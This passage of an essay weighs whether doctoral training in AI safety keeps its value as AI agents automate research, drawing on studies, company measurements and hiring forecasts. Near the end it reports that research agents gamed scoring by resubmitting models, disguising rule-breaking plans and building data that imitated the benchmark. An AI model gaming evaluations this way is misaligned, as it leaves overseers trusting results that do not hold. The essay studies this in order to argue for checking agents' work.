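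Five of the eight firms succeeded, which is encouraging, but all eight had chosen to apply and had passed an initial selection. Firms can put their best people on a short task, so the trial is weak evidence about the average employee. The trial also tested whether firms could carry out somebody else's idea. Even the most capable firms preferred to have what the researchers call an external "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to decide what the project should achieve and take responsibility for its direction.

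Consultants are therefore a much better remedy for switching too late than for switching too early. In the invented field, a late switch loses 30 units of junior research, or 30 years of one fellow's work. At 1,800 hours a year and the $45 to $350 an hour that the paid firms charged, funders could buy that time for about $2.4 million to $19 million. They would also need firms with available staff and senior researchers with time to direct them. In the study, small firms often lacked capacity, and large ones wanted minimum contract sizes.

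After an early switch, the same money would achieve much less because the field would be short of senior researchers to decide what the consultants should work on. Each additional consulting contract would give the remaining seniors another project to direct. A firm that manages its own staff could still save a senior much of the day-to-day supervision, so each senior might be able to direct more research than with a team of new fellows.

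## Whether AI systems that do research make long training less valuable

Consulting firms can do AI safety projects if a senior researcher sets the goals. AI agents (models that write code, run experiments and act on the results with little supervision) can now do some of the same work much more cheaply. If the agents keep improving, someone who starts a PhD in 2027 may graduate into a field where AI does most of the research. People disagree about whether that would make the training worthless or more valuable.

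One view is that AI will do the research before today's students graduate. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A student who starts in autumn 2027 will then be about six months into the degree and probably still working on other people's ideas. Sohl-Dickstein makes a milder version of the argument when he warns about spending two years on a project that AI could soon do in three days.

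The opposing view is that AI will take over routine research tasks first, and that people who can choose good questions and recognise bad answers will then become more valuable because each can direct far more work. This favours doing a PhD if Gleave is right that a PhD teaches judgement better than most jobs do.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes both claims. It says people have the advantage in research taste and judgement "for now", but adds that taste may be "just another AI capability" that systems fail at for a while and then master. The two sides therefore largely agree about the present but disagree about how long the human advantage will last. A student who graduates in 2032 needs it to last well beyond then.

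### Agents with a score to improve

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known faults in language models, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each fault, the agents tried to improve a small open model's scores on three to five benchmarks.

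Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It then looked at the other agents' results and tried again. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

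For comparison, 28 people submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the researchers then implemented. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long cost about $130 in model fees, at about $4 an hour each, while eight hours of one person's time cost $1,200.

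Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human participants had one attempt and couldn't use the scores to improve their ideas. The agents made about 150 scored attempts at each fault, and the best of 150 noisy scores is probably too high. The participants also had only half the experience that Gleave thinks a research lead needs. Chen and colleagues accept that people at the leading companies might have done better.

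In another experiment, the researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so an experienced person's choice of starting point made no measurable difference. This result is more worrying for people who hope to make a career of their judgement. But the agents could abandon the human idea after a fair try, and the agents in both groups had read the same human-written literature.

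In another test, closer to what AI companies do, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten faults, so it doesn't show that the model was nearly as safe overall.

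People still chose the faults, checked the benchmarks and built the system that kept the agents from seeing the test data. The first author, Chen Yueh-Han, was an Anthropic fellow, so a fellowship project can consist of designing a good test and directing agents, without running each experiment by hand.

### Agents without one

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used the same model and got a much worse result. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about the structure and control of language models' personas, and the other about detecting changes in the data given to models that analyse tables. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs to write a publishable paper. Researchers who had written the original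 papers graded the results.

The agents did all the engineering. They fixed crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. But the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One grader thought the agent had tried a few signals that didn't work and then concluded, without good reason, that no useful signal existed.

The agents began with hypotheses similar to the original authors', but in deciding what to do with them they made mistakes that a good supervisor would correct in a first-year student. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and they responded to AI reviewers' criticism of the design mostly by adding caveats. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

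Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers. Nearly all the failures recurred when one question was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, so a fault in one model or program is a less likely explanation. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors, so even specialists can underestimate how soon a skill will be automated.

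The difference between the two studies probably comes from the tasks. Chen's agents could tell within an hour or so whether a method had worked, while Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Much AI safety research starts with a vague worry about AI, and the skill of turning that worry into a good test therefore still matters, at least for models like these.

### Measurements by the companies

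Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least did large parts under close direction. None of the work reached full autonomy, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as finding a problem, solving it and deploying the solution with no human involvement.

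Anthropic rated its own work, using internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The 26% figure may also be a poor guide to safety research, which received only about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development in a sample week in July. Anthropic notes, however, that some safety research needs more human time than computing.

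OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had achieved its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. This is consistent with the claim, since a human intern would also need help, but it means that someone had to recognise when the agent was going wrong.

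By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was also using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output, which fits the view that execution will be automated first.

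METR's November report on Anthropic offers some support to both sides. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether a shortage of human judgement is one of them.

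### Whether AI will learn judgement

Ord gave Wiblin a reason to expect AI systems' judgement to lag behind their skill at mathematics and coding. Models improved quickly at those two because developers could have them attempt a problem many times and check each answer. Most other skills can't be checked this way. It may take years to find out whether a research question was a good choice, and experts may still disagree then.

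AI reviewers might eventually provide the check. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own final reviews pointed out many of the same faults as the human graders did. If AI can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its verdicts to train better researchers. But both papers in the experiment deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts.

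Anthropic has some direct evidence of improvement. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while investigating a problem with Claude, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 gave the better answer 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

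These figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly. The increase is more informative, although it is only about 17 of the 129 cases. Choosing the next step in an investigation is also easier than deciding which investigation to start.

Anthropic argues that AI could speed up progress enormously even if it never develops good research taste, since most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, which could leave developers confident that a dangerous model is safe.

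If they are right, safety research will need human judgement for longer than work on making models more capable. But their argument also counts against relying on a PhD, because it implies that trained people would miss the errors too. Gleave also thinks most PhDs give too little practice in judging what matters for safety, so a student who wants to be useful in this role would have to get that practice elsewhere.

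### What happens to junior work

The employers Teichman interviewed for MATS in late 2025 expected to need fewer junior staff for technical execution within two to five years, or between late 2027 and late 2030. They expected research taste, strategic judgement, people skills and the ability to direct AI systems to become more important. Most of the technical organisations thought Connectors, who create new research agendas, would become more valuable within two years, but at the time they still mainly wanted Iterators, who run experiments on existing agendas.

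Some of them had already seen experience make a difference. Senior engineers notice when an agent has designed code badly and tell it what to change. Juniors often accept the code, and someone has to rewrite it later. This is evidence that AI can make experienced people more valuable, though it concerns engineering more than research. The hiring forecasts are less certain, and MATS hadn't formally checked how well its 2024 report on the same subject had held up.

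Employers outside AI safety may already be hiring fewer young people. Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists found "suggestive evidence" of slower hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but no meaningful rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed ones. These findings don't show what will happen to junior researchers, but they fit what the MATS interviewees expected.

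The fast route depends heavily on junior work, because fellows learn by carrying out a mentor's ideas. MATS pays fellows $40 an hour for a 40-hour week, ten times the model fees for one of Chen's agents, and fellows also take up the mentor's time. A mentor who mainly wants experiments done will soon have little reason to take a fellow. A mentor who wants to train a future colleague will still take one, but the fellow will take up the mentor's time without saving much of it.

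An employer that stops hiring junior researchers saves money and supervisors' time immediately, but the resulting shortage of senior researchers appears years later, as it does after an early switch away from doctorates. No single employer has much reason to prevent the shortage, because competitors can hire the people it trains. Funders could pay employers to keep junior posts for training, and judge those posts by how well the juniors learn to choose and check projects.

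Doctoral students are somewhat protected from being replaced by AI agents, since universities exist partly to teach and a student's research output doesn't have to justify the scholarship. But a supervisor who recruited students mainly to write code may also prefer agents. A student hired for a fixed engineering project is paid less than a junior employee but is about as likely to be replaced.

Newcomers may also lose informal teaching. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. An Anthropic employee said that asking colleagues for small favours, such as help with a script, used to create "a little mutual awareness", and that asking Claude is faster but loses that contact. Senior researchers can manage without these conversations, but fellows may rely on them to meet people who could later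 give them a reference.

### Learning from agents' experiments

Ord warned that a researcher who delegates a four-hour task misses what they would have learned by doing it. Students who delegate everything could graduate with several papers and very little judgement. Their publication records would look better than those of earlier students, so employers might not notice the lack of judgement until they put one of these graduates in charge of a team.

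Agents could also help people learn faster. Gleave argues for five years of practice partly because experiments are slow, so a student sees only about ten results during a PhD. Chen's agents produced about 150 results on one fault within two days. Gleave advises students to write down predictions of their adviser's opinions. A student who did the same for each experimental result could get far more practice in a month than students used to get in a degree.

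This would help fellows most, because they have the least time. Judgement could then become more valuable while a PhD became less necessary for acquiring it. This is only a possibility so far, because none of the studies here measured what people learned. It also works best for ideas that someone can test quickly on a small model. A student could become very good at predicting which method will raise a score without learning whether the score measures anything important.

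Checking agents' work would teach some of that. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of those cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents had disguised a plan that broke the rules or built training data that imitated the benchmark. A junior researcher who looked for such cases, with a mentor checking for any they missed, would practise a skill that employers will need for as long as people supervise agents.

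### Which skills are worth years of training

In Ben-Porath's formula, a later arrival of transformative AI adds a lot to the value of judgement but little to the value of a technique that AI is about to take over. Suppose the interest rate is zero and k is 0.05 for judgement and 0.5 for the technique. Judgement then loses about 5% of its value each year and the technique about 39%. If each is worth 1 unit a year at first and the graduate has five years left to use them, judgement is worth 4.4 units in total and the technique 1.8. With ten years left, the figures are 7.9 and 2.0.

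A technique learned early in a PhD may not stay useful until graduation. At the same rate of loss, it keeps only about 14% of its value after four years. Even someone who expects transformative AI in 2040 has little reason to spend a doctorate perfecting a technique.

The two views also move the break-even date in opposite directions. In the earlier invented example, the graduate starts two units behind the fast entrant but produces 2 units a year to the fast entrant's 1, and so catches up in two years. Suppose agents raise the graduate's output to 4 units a year, because the graduate has better judgement, and the fast entrant's to only 1.5. The graduate then catches up in about ten months. If agents choose research directions as well as the graduate does, both people produce the same amount and the graduate never catches up.

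Someone who thinks AI will do the research soon should learn skills that are useful within months, such as directing current agents and building tests for dangerous behaviour. People may also be needed for longer in work that depends on persuasion, for example in government, than in running experiments. Someone who thinks judgement will become more valuable should practise choosing questions, designing measurements and deciding when to abandon an approach, and can take longer to learn these skills.

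Under either view, trainees should learn to design good tests and check what agents produce. Either way, a PhD or fellowship that offers plenty of practice in this is a reasonable choice, but a doctorate spent writing code for a supervisor's fixed project is a poor one.

### An experiment to decide between them

Researchers could settle much of this by extending the method Kirgis and colleagues used. They would take questions from unpublished safety papers and give each question to four teams with the same agents, budget and deadline. In one team the agents would work alone. A recent fellow, a recent PhD graduate and someone with five years in a research job would each direct one of the other teams. The graders wouldn't know which team had written which paper.

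If the agents alone did as well as everyone else, long training would have lost most of its value for research. If the graduate and the experienced employee did much better than the fellow, judgement would still matter, and the gap between the graduate and the employee would suggest whether people need a PhD to acquire it. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models would show whether judgement was becoming more or less valuable. Chen and colleagues' comparison of research directions chosen by humans and by agents is the closest to this experiment so far, but it covers only problems with a score.

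The experiment would be slow and expensive because each question needs an unpublished paper and days of an expert's time. It would also need many more than two questions, because researchers differ so much. Until someone runs it, students can watch how often OpenAI's researchers have to step in during half-day tasks and whether agents start to do more of the planning. If agents are producing good answers to open-ended questions in 2028, a student will have strong grounds to leave a PhD early. The case for finishing will be stronger if agents still give up on good ideas after five hours.
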